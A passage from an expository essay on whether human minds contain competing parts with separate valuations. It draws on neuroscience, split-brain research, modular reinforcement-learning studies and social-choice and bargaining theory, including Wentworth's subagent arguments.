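Suppose one place offers 6 units of food and 1 of water, and another offers 2 of food and 5 of water. If each amount is multiplied by the animal's need for it, with hunger at 1 and thirst at 0.2, the first place is worth 6.2 and the second 3. If the two needs swap, the first is worth 2.2 and the second 5.4, so the animal changes its preference without learning anything new, much as the salt-deprived rats did. The evidence offered for separate valuations is slight so far. In a small set of recordings from one monkey, some dopamine neurons responded more to signs of food and others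 more to signs of drink.

Dopamine signals also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, which bears on McClure's dispute with Kable and Glimcher. In 2024, Ali Mohebi and colleagues reported different discount rates in different parts of the rat striatum. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues found different rates in individual dopamine neurons in mice, and each neuron's rate in one task was related to its rate in another. Rats therefore have areas with different rates, which Glimcher and his colleagues had looked for in people without success. These findings give little support to McClure's original division, because the delays in the rat study were far shorter than in his, and the ventral striatum, which he had linked to impatience, discounted future rewards least steeply.

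These varied rates could even be the source of the single curve that Kable and Glimcher measured. Kurth-Nelson and David Redish showed in a 2009 model that many learners that each discount exponentially can behave hyperbolically as a group. If their rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare, the average of e^(−rD) is exactly 1/(1 + kD), which is Ainslie's formula. A scanner would then detect a single hyperbolic valuation even though electrodes would find many exponential ones.

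None of these findings requires competing parts. Byrnes already assumes hundreds of predictors, and his account requires only that the thought as a whole gets one number. Millidge's model also adds everything up before the animal chooses. But a set of learners with separate rewards or separate horizons has most of what a modular agent needs, so parts would be easier to build from these learners than from a single score. To establish that the learners are competing parts, someone would have to show that their outputs reach the striatum as separate bids, without being added together first.

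### When the hemispheres are disconnected

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested people who had had this operation. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. When the researchers flashed the name of an object to the left of where a patient was looking, he typically said that he had seen nothing, but he could find the object by touch with his left hand.

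Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to the right hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel and his right to one of a chicken. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had apparently made up a reason for the choice without information about what had prompted it, rather like the narrating program in Sotala's robot.

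In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could indicate, by speaking or with either hand, whether something had appeared on either side of their visual field and roughly where. But neither patient could reliably compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves consciousness whole. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and that one hemisphere can cue the other through small movements of the head or eyes.

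In 2025 a team that included Volz and Michael Miller described a patient whose surgeon had left only about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. The two hemispheres remained well coordinated, in behaviour and in brain scans, whereas a complete cut widely disrupted this coordination.

All of these tests concern what each hemisphere knows. Two hemispheres could have identical values and still act differently because they have seen different things. If only one half of the student's brain had seen the message from her friends, one hand might reach for her coat and the other for her notes, even if both halves liked company equally.

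Conflicts between the hands look more like conflicts of value. Vicki, a patient, told the journalist David Wolman in 2012 that for months after surgery her hands had fought over what to take from the wardrobe or the supermarket shelf. Such conflicts usually fade. They can also follow damage to parts of the frontal lobe that help to hold back unwanted movements, so the hand may just be grabbing what is in front of it. To show that the hand's movements reflect a separate value, someone would have to find that it picks the same things over others from one week to the next.

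LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga tried to measure values in P.S. in 1977. Unusually, P.S.'s right hemisphere could answer questions by arranging letters. Asked what job he wanted, he said "draughtsman", but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". He also rated how much he liked various things, using each hemisphere separately. On a day when his right hemisphere gave more negative ratings than his left, he was hard to manage, and on a day when they agreed, he was calm. This evidence comes from one teenager with an unusual brain, and ratings that change between sessions look more like moods than lasting values.

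Other patients showed more agreement. In 1979 Sperry, Eran Zaidel and Dahlia Zaidel found that the right hemispheres of two patients responded to pictures of people with sensible approval or disapproval, including a thumbs-down for Hitler. Gazzaniga showed a frightening film to another patient's right hemisphere, and she said she felt scared but didn't know why. Feelings seem to cross between the hemispheres more easily than facts, presumably because the hemispheres still share a brainstem and a bloodstream.

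Even if a split-brain patient had two clearly different sets of values, that would not show that other people do. Each half of the brain may be able to do alone what the two normally do together, so the patient could have had one valuation before the operation and two after it.

### An experiment that could decide it

The evidence supports part of the mechanism claim. Brains contain separate drives, learning systems that predict rewards over different time spans, and at least two ways of controlling an action. Nobody has yet recorded a brain ranking the same options in two complete and contrary ways at once, with each ranking able to drive behaviour by itself. On present evidence, it seems more likely that several learning systems feed into a shared valuation than that separate valuations compete only when the brain selects an action.

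Researchers can test whether the brain computes one valuation or several by disabling the area where the values would be combined. Choices should become erratic if there is a single valuation, whereas separate parts should each go on ranking their own kind of reward. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2007 that people with damage to the lower middle of the frontal lobe were less consistent in simple preferences, such as which of two foods they liked better. This favours a single valuation. But when Matthew Gardner and colleagues shut down part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats in the 2010s, the rats went on choosing between foods as before. The researchers may have shut down the wrong area, or one that matters only for new decisions.

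A better version would use animals that are both hungry and thirsty, and would offer new combinations of amounts and delays on every trial so that habit could not help. The experimenters would first find an area whose activity reflects the combined worth of food and water, then silence it briefly on some trials. There are three outcomes to look for:

- If the animal can no longer tell a large amount of food from a small one, the area was doing all the valuing.
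- If it still picks more food over less and more water over less, but chooses at random between food and water, it has two valuations that need a common scale to be compared.
- If it also chooses sensibly between food and water, the valuations can compete without that area, as theories of parts predict, unless a second area also combines them.

To rule out that last possibility, the experimenters would have to record from the striatum during the same trials. If they found separate bids for food and water arriving there together, and the bids ranked the options differently, they would have the evidence that the mechanism claim has lacked. If each option instead arrived with one combined value, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for hunger and thirst in that animal.

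## Whether a well-designed brain would contain conflicting parts

Until someone runs such an experiment, we can ask which kind of brain natural selection would have favoured. Inner conflict looks like poor design. A student who keeps putting her phone away and taking it out again neither revises well nor enjoys her evening. An animal that dithered like this between feeding and hiding would eat less and be in more danger than one that did whichever was better. Since the parts of one animal survive or die together, selection should have removed any tendency they had to work against each other.

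Genes are a partial exception. Some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, and selection can favour different effects for the mother's genes and the father's, for example on how much a child demands from her mother. Many of these genes are active in the brain, and biologists including William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and David Haig have suggested that they could explain some of the conflict within a person. But a conflict between genes over how a brain grows could just produce a brain with one set of aims that is a compromise, rather than two competing sets.

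### Conflict in a brain built for one purpose

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible structure can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with each other, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Selection that acts only on the whole animal can therefore produce conflict within its brain.

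A brain with unlimited computing power could work out the best action in every situation, so it would gain nothing from conflicting parts. Real brains have a limited number of cells, and each cell receives only some of the available information. A well-designed brain is therefore the best arrangement of limited components, and the best component may be one that responds to few of the animal's needs.

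A made-up case shows how a well-designed brain could contain conflicting parts. Suppose a thirsty animal decides each day whether to walk to a waterhole. Drinking has a value of 4, meeting a predator has a value of -10, and a predator is at the waterhole on half of the days. No unit in the animal's brain can respond to both thirst and danger, so one unit responds to thirst and another to the predator's smell.

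If the thirst unit triggered the walk only when walking was good for the animal on average, the animal would never drink, because a walk is worth 4 on safe days and 4 − 10 = −6 on days with a predator, which averages −1. If instead the thirst unit pushes for water regardless of danger, and the danger unit blocks the walk whenever it detects a predator, the animal drinks only on safe days. It then gains 2 a day on average, as much as an unlimited brain could achieve.

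On dangerous days these units push the animal in opposite directions. An animal that needed only water would do better without the danger unit, and one that needed only safety would do best never to leave home. The units conflict in that sense, but the animal needs both.

One could equally describe the two units as a single rule with two inputs, "go if thirsty and there is no predator". The thirst unit can ignore danger because the other unit deals with it, so its narrowness looks more like a division of labour than selfishness. The units also never dither, because the danger unit overrides the thirst unit as soon as it is active. Opposition between components can be good design, but the student's wasted hour needs further explanation.

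The mathematical result applies to the best possible structures under given limits, but evolution often produces worse ones. The result also shows only that an optimal structure *can* contain conflict. It doesn't show how many of the problems a human brain faces have optimal solutions that contain conflict.

The limited capacity of each part of the brain may explain specialisation more easily than conflict. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) investigate the hypothesis that specialisation and hierarchy both arise because each unit in a system has limited capacity. But specialised parts need not conflict. The student has separate brain areas for seeing her notes and for turning the page, and these areas cooperate.

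Specialists can conflict only over something they can't all have. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides a limited supply of the resources neurons need to fire among brain systems with different tasks. Only the system itself has information about how much its task requires. Suppose two systems need 4 and 5 units from a supply of 10. There is enough for both, but if each system gained from having a surplus, each would request more than it needed, and the coordinator could not rely on the requests. This is a problem for a divided brain, but the model assumes competing systems, so it can't explain why a brain would contain them.

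### Protection against harmful mutations

Bisin and Iantchev's *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (2010) argues that selection might also favour a divided brain because harmful mutations do less damage to it. The paper compares two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, every module connects to the others, and together they produce one action. In the modular hierarchy, two advisory modules recommend actions independently, and a motivational module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to a reference action of its own.

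For example, suppose an animal does best by foraging for 6 hours a day. One adviser recommends 6 hours, the other has a mutation and recommends 9, and the motivational module's reference is 7. Since 6 is closer to 7 than 9 is, the animal forages for 6 hours and the mutation does no harm. If another mutation moved the reference to 8, the animal would follow the faulty adviser.

Bisin and Iantchev assume that harmful mutations outnumber the ones that undo them, and that every mutation in the unitary design affects the animal's behaviour. In the hierarchy, the number that affect behaviour is at most the number in the module with the most mutations. If the three modules had 2, 1 and 1 mutations, 4 would affect behaviour in the unitary design but no more than 2 in the hierarchy. They prove that in a stable environment a population with the hierarchy grows faster in the long run, whatever the starting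 numbers and even if the hierarchy saves no energy.

In a fluctuating environment, the unitary design may respond more precisely to changes, but the hierarchy still does better if its own precision is above a certain level. Conflict between advisers is useful in itself here because it makes animals behave differently from each other. When the environment changes in a way that none of them can detect, some may already be doing the right thing. Bisin and Iantchev contrast this with earlier models by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin and by Nick Netzer, in which today's inner conflicts are left over from particular choices our ancestors faced.

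The result for stable environments follows almost directly from the assumption about which mutations matter. The hierarchy has a spare adviser and the unitary design has no spare parts, so the hierarchy unsurprisingly withstands damage better.

The advisers' conflict is also not a conflict of values. Both advisers recommend the best action until a mutation changes one of them, so in the stable case they disagree only because at least one is faulty. The student, however, is torn between work and company, and would be even if every part of her brain worked perfectly.

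### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, point out that an animal with several distinct needs and one body has to settle conflicts between them at some point. A single learner does this before it learns anything, by combining the needs into one reward, whereas a modular agent can wait until it combines its learners' estimates to choose an action.

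The simulated animal lives on a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It has an internal level for each resource, comparable to blood sugar or body water, with a target of 5. All four levels start at 0.5 and fall by 0.004 at every step. Each level rises according to how much of its resource the animal finds in the next square. The animal sees its own levels and the nine squares around it, and must learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

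In the modular version, each of four learners receives reward only for moving its own level closer to the target. The program adds up their estimates for each direction and usually moves in the direction with the highest total. To make the comparison fair, Dulberg and colleagues gave both versions about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, the same information, and the discount factor that had worked best for the single learner.

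Programmers usually make a learner act at random for a while, because otherwise it may settle for the first thing that works. In these simulations, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over a period that the researchers varied from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the modular version did about equally well with all of them. Even with a period of one step, the modular version matched or beat the best single learners. It also reached stable levels sooner, whereas the single learner first overshot its targets.

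A likely reason is that when the animal goes to one corner for water, the learners for its other needs also learn what is there. Palm and Schwenker (2019), in *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations*, had already suggested that pursuing one motive can serve as exploration for the others. This might help the student who never tries the Wednesday choir because she underestimates how much she would enjoy the company. If she also had a learner for music, it might lead her to go once, and her learner for company could then correct its estimate.

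Dulberg and colleagues also tested an abrupt change in one need. Halfway through the animal's life, they fixed one level at 20, a value the animal had never experienced. Over 50 runs of each version, the modular one kept the other three levels stable. The change badly disturbed the single learner's control of them, which did not clearly recover.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formula. The single learner's reward was the fall in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is one level's distance from its target. In the modular version, each of the four learners received the fall in its own d². Suppose one level is 2 below its target and the animal reduces the gap to 1. If the other levels are on target, the reward is 4 − 1 = 3 in both versions. But if the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the square root falls only from 225.036 to 225.002. The single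 learner's reward is then about 0.03, while the modular learner whose level improved still gets 3.

When the researchers fixed one level, they also nearly removed the single learner's incentive to maintain the others. A single learner whose reward was the plain sum of the four would not have had this problem, but the 2022 comparison does not include one. Even with that reward, the unfamiliar reading of 20 could have disrupted the single learner, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the formula explains.

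The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. The modular agents again explored without outside help. They also coped with change again, and continued to do well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The paper attributes these two advantages to the exploration and to more efficient internal representations. It suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves".

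### When several learners amount to one

Several learners can come to the same conclusions as a single learner. Suppose they discount the future equally, and each estimates how much of its own reward will follow from an action, given what the animal will actually do afterwards. Their estimates then add up to the expected total of all their rewards, which is what a single learner with the summed reward would estimate. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that such learners can arrive at the best policy for the whole animal, but that the result fails if each learner calculates as if it will make all the later choices itself.

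Suppose the student can join a study group or take the bus into town, where she will then choose between the library and the bar. One of her learners receives reward for work and the other for company.

| Evening | Work | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study group | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Bus, then library | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bus, then bar | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Once she is in town, the library has the higher total, 10 to 9. If both learners take this into account, the work learner values the bus at 10 and the company learner values it at 0. The study group then wins by 12 to 10, as it would with a single learner.

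If each learner instead expects to choose what the student does in town, the work learner values the bus at 10 because of the library, and the company learner values it at 9 because of the bar. The bus wins by 19 to 12, so the student goes into town, ends up in the library and sees nobody, for a total of 10.

*Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, produces this mistake when several learners share a body, because each learner values the next situation by its own best action there. A variant called *Sarsa* avoids the mistake by using the action the animal actually takes next. Dulberg and colleagues used a standard version of Q-learning, so their four learners were prone to the mistake. It probably had little effect on them, because their discount factor of 0.5 reduced the weight of a reward five steps later to about 3%.

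If separate learners avoid the mistake and their rewards add up to the single learner's reward, they favour the same actions as the single learner once all of them have finished learning. Any advantage must therefore come from learning faster or more reliably. Separate learners can do this because each ignores whatever does not affect its own reward. If three needs each depend on 100 possible situations, a single learner may have to handle 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations, while three separate learners handle only 300 situations between them.

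The rule for combining the estimates also matters. Palm and Schwenker multiply each motive's estimate by its current urgency, much as Millidge's model multiplies expected food by hunger. They say that motives with changing urgencies have no fixed exchange rate, so one value cannot replace them. But if the brain adds the products, each option still has a single value at any moment.

At the opposite extreme, the brain could follow whichever motive has the highest product. With equal urgencies, the student would then go to the library, because 10 is the largest single figure in the table. If her need for company became one and a half times as urgent, the bar would score 13.5 and she would go there instead. If her brain added the products, she would choose the study group both times, first with a total of 12 against 10 for the next-best option, then with 15 against 13.5. Someone who switches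 between extremes looks more conflicted than someone who compromises, but she does worse if the total is the right measure. These calculations therefore support having separate learners much more clearly than they support a winner-takes-all contest between them.

### How people walk through a virtual room

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied a modular model to people. They analysed data from 25 students who wore headsets and walked across a virtual room with a curved path, blue spheres and red cubes. The students were always told to follow the path, and in some trials also to avoid the cubes, collect the spheres or do both. Each student crossed the room four times under each set of instructions, with a new layout every time.

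The model has one module for the path, one for the cubes and one for the spheres. For each object, the module gives a step the value rγᵈ, where r is the reward for reaching the object (negative for a cube), γ is the module's discount factor, and d is the object's distance after the step. The model adds up these values for all the objects and favours the direction with the highest total. When people were following all three instructions, the average r was 0.18 for spheres and −0.42 for cubes, and the average γ was 0.77 for spheres and 0.68 for cubes. With these averages, a sphere that would be two steps away after the step adds about 0.11 to the value of a direction, while a cube at the same distance subtracts about 0.19.

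The researchers estimated r and γ from three of a student's crossings and used them to predict the fourth. The table shows the angle in degrees between the predicted and actual directions at each step. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path only | Path and cubes | Path and spheres | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules, fixed γ | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
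| Modules, γ fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Modules, r set to 1, −1 or 0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modules, r and γ both estimated | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

The full model did best except when people had only the path to follow. In that case, a simpler modular version did very slightly better. All the modular versions in the table did far better than the model without modules.

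This is weaker evidence for separate valuations than it appears. The model without modules had to learn about every combination of objects from a few hundred steps, so it may have failed for lack of data. The modular model also adds everything up, so someone who believes in a single valuation could adopt the same formula and make the same predictions.

The estimates also carried over from one task to another. Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards estimated from the cube trials and the sphere trials to predict the rewards in trials with both. For spheres they predicted 0.177, and the estimate from the actual trials was 0.180. The figures were 0.415 and 0.422 for cubes, and 0.408 and 0.398 for the path. People seem to have given each aim a weight that did not depend on their other aims, as one would expect if they had learned the aims separately. However, the estimates for objects they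 were told to ignore were not stable.

The model also calculates the value of each object as if the person will walk straight to it. The student's learners make a similar mistake, because each calculates values as if it will control what the student does in town. But none of the rival models had the same modules without this assumption, so the study can't show whether people make the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also chose the three modules by hand and did not test other ways of combining them.

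### From good designs to actual brains

Design arguments can counter the objection that inner conflict is too wasteful to have evolved. They make it more likely that brains contain separate learners, especially where needs are numerous and conditions change. But evolution works by modifying existing brains, and it may never have reached the design that works best in a simulation. Even if separate learners are useful, researchers still need evidence that the brain contains them.

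The successful designs also contain less conflict than the mechanism claim requires. Both Dulberg's agents and the walking model add separate estimates together before anything competes for control of the body. This fits the view that several learning systems feed into a shared valuation. It doesn't support the agency claim, because each of Dulberg's learners is trained to predict its own reward accurately, and nothing in that training encourages it to exaggerate or scheme.

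To test whether people make the same mistake as separate learners, researchers could offer them a choice between a moderate amount of each of two rewards and a route to a place where they can have plenty of either reward but not both. If each learner values the route by its own best outcome, people will overrate it, as the student overrated the bus. Someone with a single valuation might also overrate it because she likes having options, but then she should also overrate a route to two options that serve the same need, such as two bars. Separate learners would value that route correctly, because the learner for company would count only the better bar and the learner for work would count neither.

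## Whether competing parts can settle on shared values

If people have conflicting parts, the parts must reach some kind of settlement, because most people keep roughly the same principles for years. A *consensus of values* is a settled pattern of choice that the competing parts accept or no longer disrupt. The student would have one if she studied in the week before an exam, went out at other times, and seldom fought with herself about either. Most theories of how parts could reach a consensus borrow from voting, bargaining or trade between people.

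### An old value meets a new one

Pope thinks that self-preserving circuits explain much of what people do when they reflect on morality. In his example, someone learned as a child not to steal and later becomes interested in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. On his account she now has a circuit for each value, and they conflict when she imagines robbing a bank to help people who need the money more. The circuit against stealing formed earlier, so it can influence whether she adopts utilitarianism at all, and in what form. Pope describes three outcomes:

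- She rejects utilitarianism, because any theory that permits bank robbery must be wrong. The cost is that she gets no help with questions her older values don't cover, such as which charity to support.
- She confines it. She compares charities as a utilitarian would but relies on common sense about theft.
- She reshapes it, adopting a version that tells people to follow whichever rules produce the most happiness. "Don't steal" is one of those rules.

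To reach one of these outcomes, she tries to imagine cases in which the new value clashes with the old ones. Whenever she finds one, she changes the new value, narrows its scope or gives it up. Pope calls the resulting behaviour a consensus because it comes from several components with different values.

Moral reflection often looks like competing parts settling on shared values, but it can happen without them. The philosopher John Rawls described a process he called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that professional philosophers' support for a general principle depended on the order in which they had just judged some cases, so earlier judgements do seem to shape later principles. But Rawls was describing one person revising her own opinions. She could reject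 utilitarianism, limit its scope or revise it without any competition between parts of her mind.

Pope also doesn't specify what decides between the three outcomes of the negotiation, how much an old but weak value can demand from a strong new one, or what happens when two old values disagree about a new one. A value's age can't be all that matters. Someone who has eaten pork since childhood may stop within a week of concluding that pigs suffer, although her concern for pigs is much newer than her taste for pork. Perhaps an even older value, such as not hurting others, has simply extended to pigs. But then one old value has overridden another, and Pope doesn't explain what decides which of them prevails.

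### Putting it to a vote

Majority voting is an obvious candidate for such a rule, but it can fail, as it did in the earlier example of the student with parts for work, company and rest. Whatever she did, two of the three parts would have preferred the same alternative. If her parts voted on two options at a time and dropped the loser, the order of the votes would determine how she spent the evening.

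In 1954, Kenneth May looked for circles like this in individuals' preferences. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the most intelligent partner to the best-looking one, the best-looking one to the richest one, and the richest one to the most intelligent one. No student's choices formed a circle in the opposite direction.

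In each of these choices, the preferred partner was better on two of the three qualities. Each student could have had three parts that voted, one for each quality, or could have been a single agent counting advantages.

The students may also have been unsure. Of the 62, 39 preferred the clever partner to the beautiful one, 57 the beautiful one to the rich one, and 33 the rich one to the clever one. If each student had answered every question independently with those probabilities, about 19 would have chosen in May's circle and about one in the opposite circle. That is close to what he found, so his results give little support to the idea that parts of the mind vote.

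Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and the parts may rank them in any order. No rule can then turn every set of rankings into one consistent ranking for the whole person while meeting three conditions:

- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the person.
- Her ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.
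- No single part always gets its way.

A mind could avoid this problem if its parts disagreed only in limited ways. Suppose the student's parts are deciding when to come home, and their favourite times are eight, ten and midnight. If each part likes a time less the further it is from its favourite, ten o'clock beats every other time in a majority vote. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there is such a winner whenever the options can be placed along a line so that each part's liking falls away from a single peak. The student's options of studying, sleeping and going out can't be arranged this way.

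Arrow's theorem also assumes that parts supply only rankings. A part might want to study desperately or hardly at all, and a rule that used the strength of that desire could avoid his result.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

Suppose the student has a study part and a leisure part, and each scores three possible evenings. If they fail to agree, she spends the evening switching between her notes and her phone, which is worth 0 to both. One rule is to choose the evening with the highest total score. Another, from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, is to choose the evening with the highest product of the two parts' gains over having no agreement.

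| Evening | Study part | Leisure part | Sum | Product | Sum, leisure scores tripled | Product, leisure scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Bar | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 | 24 |
| Library until eight, then bar | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 72 |

The library has the highest sum of scores, and the split evening has the highest product. If the leisure part's scores triple, the bar then has the highest sum, but the split evening still has the highest product because all three products triple.

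Tripling the leisure part's scores doesn't change its preferences. It still ranks the evenings in the same order and would accept the same gambles between them. So we couldn't tell from observing the leisure part alone whether its score for the bar should be 8 or 24. To add scores, the brain needs an exchange rate between the parts, and their separate preferences don't determine one.

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare two people's satisfaction. The comparison is easier within a brain, because two signals that reach the same neurons have a common unit. But that unit measures how much each part influences the decision. A part could have a lot of influence because its circuit is old or well practised, so its influence may not reflect how much what it wants matters to the person.

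Nash's rule doesn't need the exchange rate, but its result depends heavily on what each part gets if they fail to agree. Suppose an evening of dithering is worth 3.5 to the leisure part, because the student spends most of it on her phone. The library is now worse for that part than dithering. Multiplying the two parts' gains over dithering gives 1 × 4.5 = 4.5 for the bar and only 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the split evening, so the bar wins. A part that does quite well without an agreement can therefore demand more. Applying Nash's rule to a mind requires measuring what each part gets from indecision, and nobody seems to have tried.

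John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' scores. He assumed that each member has consistent preferences over gambles, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The proof doesn't determine the weights, so a theorist still needs another way to decide how to weigh one member's scores against another's.

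Harsanyi's assumptions rule out some reasonable-looking compromises. In the table, no weights make the split evening win. If the leisure part's weight is less than 4/3 of the study part's, the library beats the split evening, and if it is more than 5/4, the bar does. This happens because a gamble with a 5/9 chance of the library and a 4/9 chance of the bar is worth an average of 6 to the study part and 4.1 to the leisure part, which is slightly better than the split evening. Nash also let the parties agree on gambles. If the student's parts can do so, a roughly even coin toss between the library and the bar narrowly beats the split evening under his rule too. A student with many free evenings could get the same result by alternating.

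If the student met all of Harsanyi's conditions, she would choose exactly as if she had a single valuation with several inputs. Her choices can therefore be evidence of separate parts only where they are inconsistent, and inconsistency can have other causes.

### Giving every part a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, considers a group whose members must all agree to any change. He was thinking partly about financial markets, which can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can reliably take money from them, without behaving as if they were maximising any one thing. He thought the same might be true of people.

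His example is someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. She has *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If she thought the two pizzas were equally good, she would swap for a small bonus. Two parts with vetoes would produce this behaviour if one cared only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. Both would agree to a pizza with both toppings.

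Wentworth argues that a group of parts with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. Each part has its own complete ranking, and the person accepts a change only if no part objects. He extends the argument to choices that depend on history. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, but Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia. One can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states, which she can't swap for each other.

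Human choices depend on history too, so Wentworth suggests that people behave approximately like a committee with vetoes. He would bet that a complete scan of a brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one. But his argument is about how to describe behaviour. It shows that a committee could have produced certain choices, and a single valuation that took history into account could have produced them too.

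People do cling to what they have. In 1989 Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students given a free choice between the two split almost evenly. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and a mind with a single set of values could do that. A strict veto is also implausible. If a part that cared only about mugs could block the swap, no amount of chocolate would change a student's mind, yet she would surely give up her mug for a hundred bars.

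One reader of *Why Subagents?* objected that unanimity sounds more like a well-unified mind than an ordinary person with akrasia, in whom groups of parts fight for control. Another reader replied that only parts strong enough to block a given decision need to agree. This seems more realistic, but it brings back the problem of comparing strength, because we would need to know how strong a part must be to block a decision.

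### Contracts between parts

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong, after the alignment researcher Nate Soares pointed out that members of a committee can make deals. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them must choose a pizza together. They score three of the options like this:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
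| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They could do better by giving up both vetoes in advance, so that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

Whether David would sign depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 they start with mushroom and get one offer of anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and get one offer of pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat 20 mushroom and 80 anchovy pizzas, worth 120 to John and 260 to David. If both give them up, they eat 20 anchovy and 80 pepperoni pizzas, and David's total falls to 220.

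Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for John and David to draw lots when they sign. In this case John is certain to give up his veto, and David has a one in four chance of giving up his. On average they then eat 80 anchovy and 20 pepperoni pizzas. The amount of anchovy hasn't changed, but 20 pepperoni pizzas have replaced 20 mushroom ones, and John and David are each better off by 20.

When the parts agree on how to rank two options but leave a third unranked against both, they can gain in the same way, by filling in the missing preferences at random with the right probabilities. Once they have filled every such gap, a single scale can represent all their choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that parts which can make binding contracts have a reason to adopt a single valuation, though they describe their argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous.

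If they are right, lasting inner conflict is harder to explain as competition between parts, because the student's study and leisure parts have had years to reach an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a third party could earn money by arranging contracts that traders in a market have missed. The closest equivalent in a mind is probably a therapist who helps a client's parts agree.

They also raise some difficulties with their own account. The parts look ahead when signing the contract but ignore later offers when trading, which is odd. This would make sense if something else, such as evolution, adjusted the parts beforehand. The parts must also agree about which offers are likely. If the study part expects far more invitations than the leisure part does, there may be no probability that suits both, though they might be able to bet on the difference.

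The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, argues that the contract is unnecessary. John and David miss out on pepperoni only because they judge each trade by itself. They could instead follow his Caprice Rule, which is to never make a series of trades if another available series would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, and otherwise to choose arbitrarily. If they can see that anchovy may lead to pepperoni, they will accept anchovy, and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. They don't end up with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, and they still have no fixed preference between pepperoni and anchovy. If they can't see the later offer coming, missing it gives them no reason to change their preferences.

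Wentworth replied that people can plan ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley answered that they can then treat each step as a gamble. In his example of a choice between careers, accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, accountancy with a small pay rise scores 0 and 11, and music scores 10 and 0. Someone unsure how to weigh the two gives love anywhere between 40% and 60% of the weight. At 40%, accountancy beats music by 6 to 4, and at 60% it loses by 4 to 6, so she has no preference between them, with or without the pay rise.

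Suppose that if she tries music, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will offer her the better-paid accountancy job. Another commenter's definition of a bad strategy implies that she must try music, because every possible result is either better than ordinary accountancy or not comparable with it. Thornley rejects this, and he seems right. She would very probably end up as a musician, and it would be strange if a small chance of slightly better-paid accountancy meant she had to try music.

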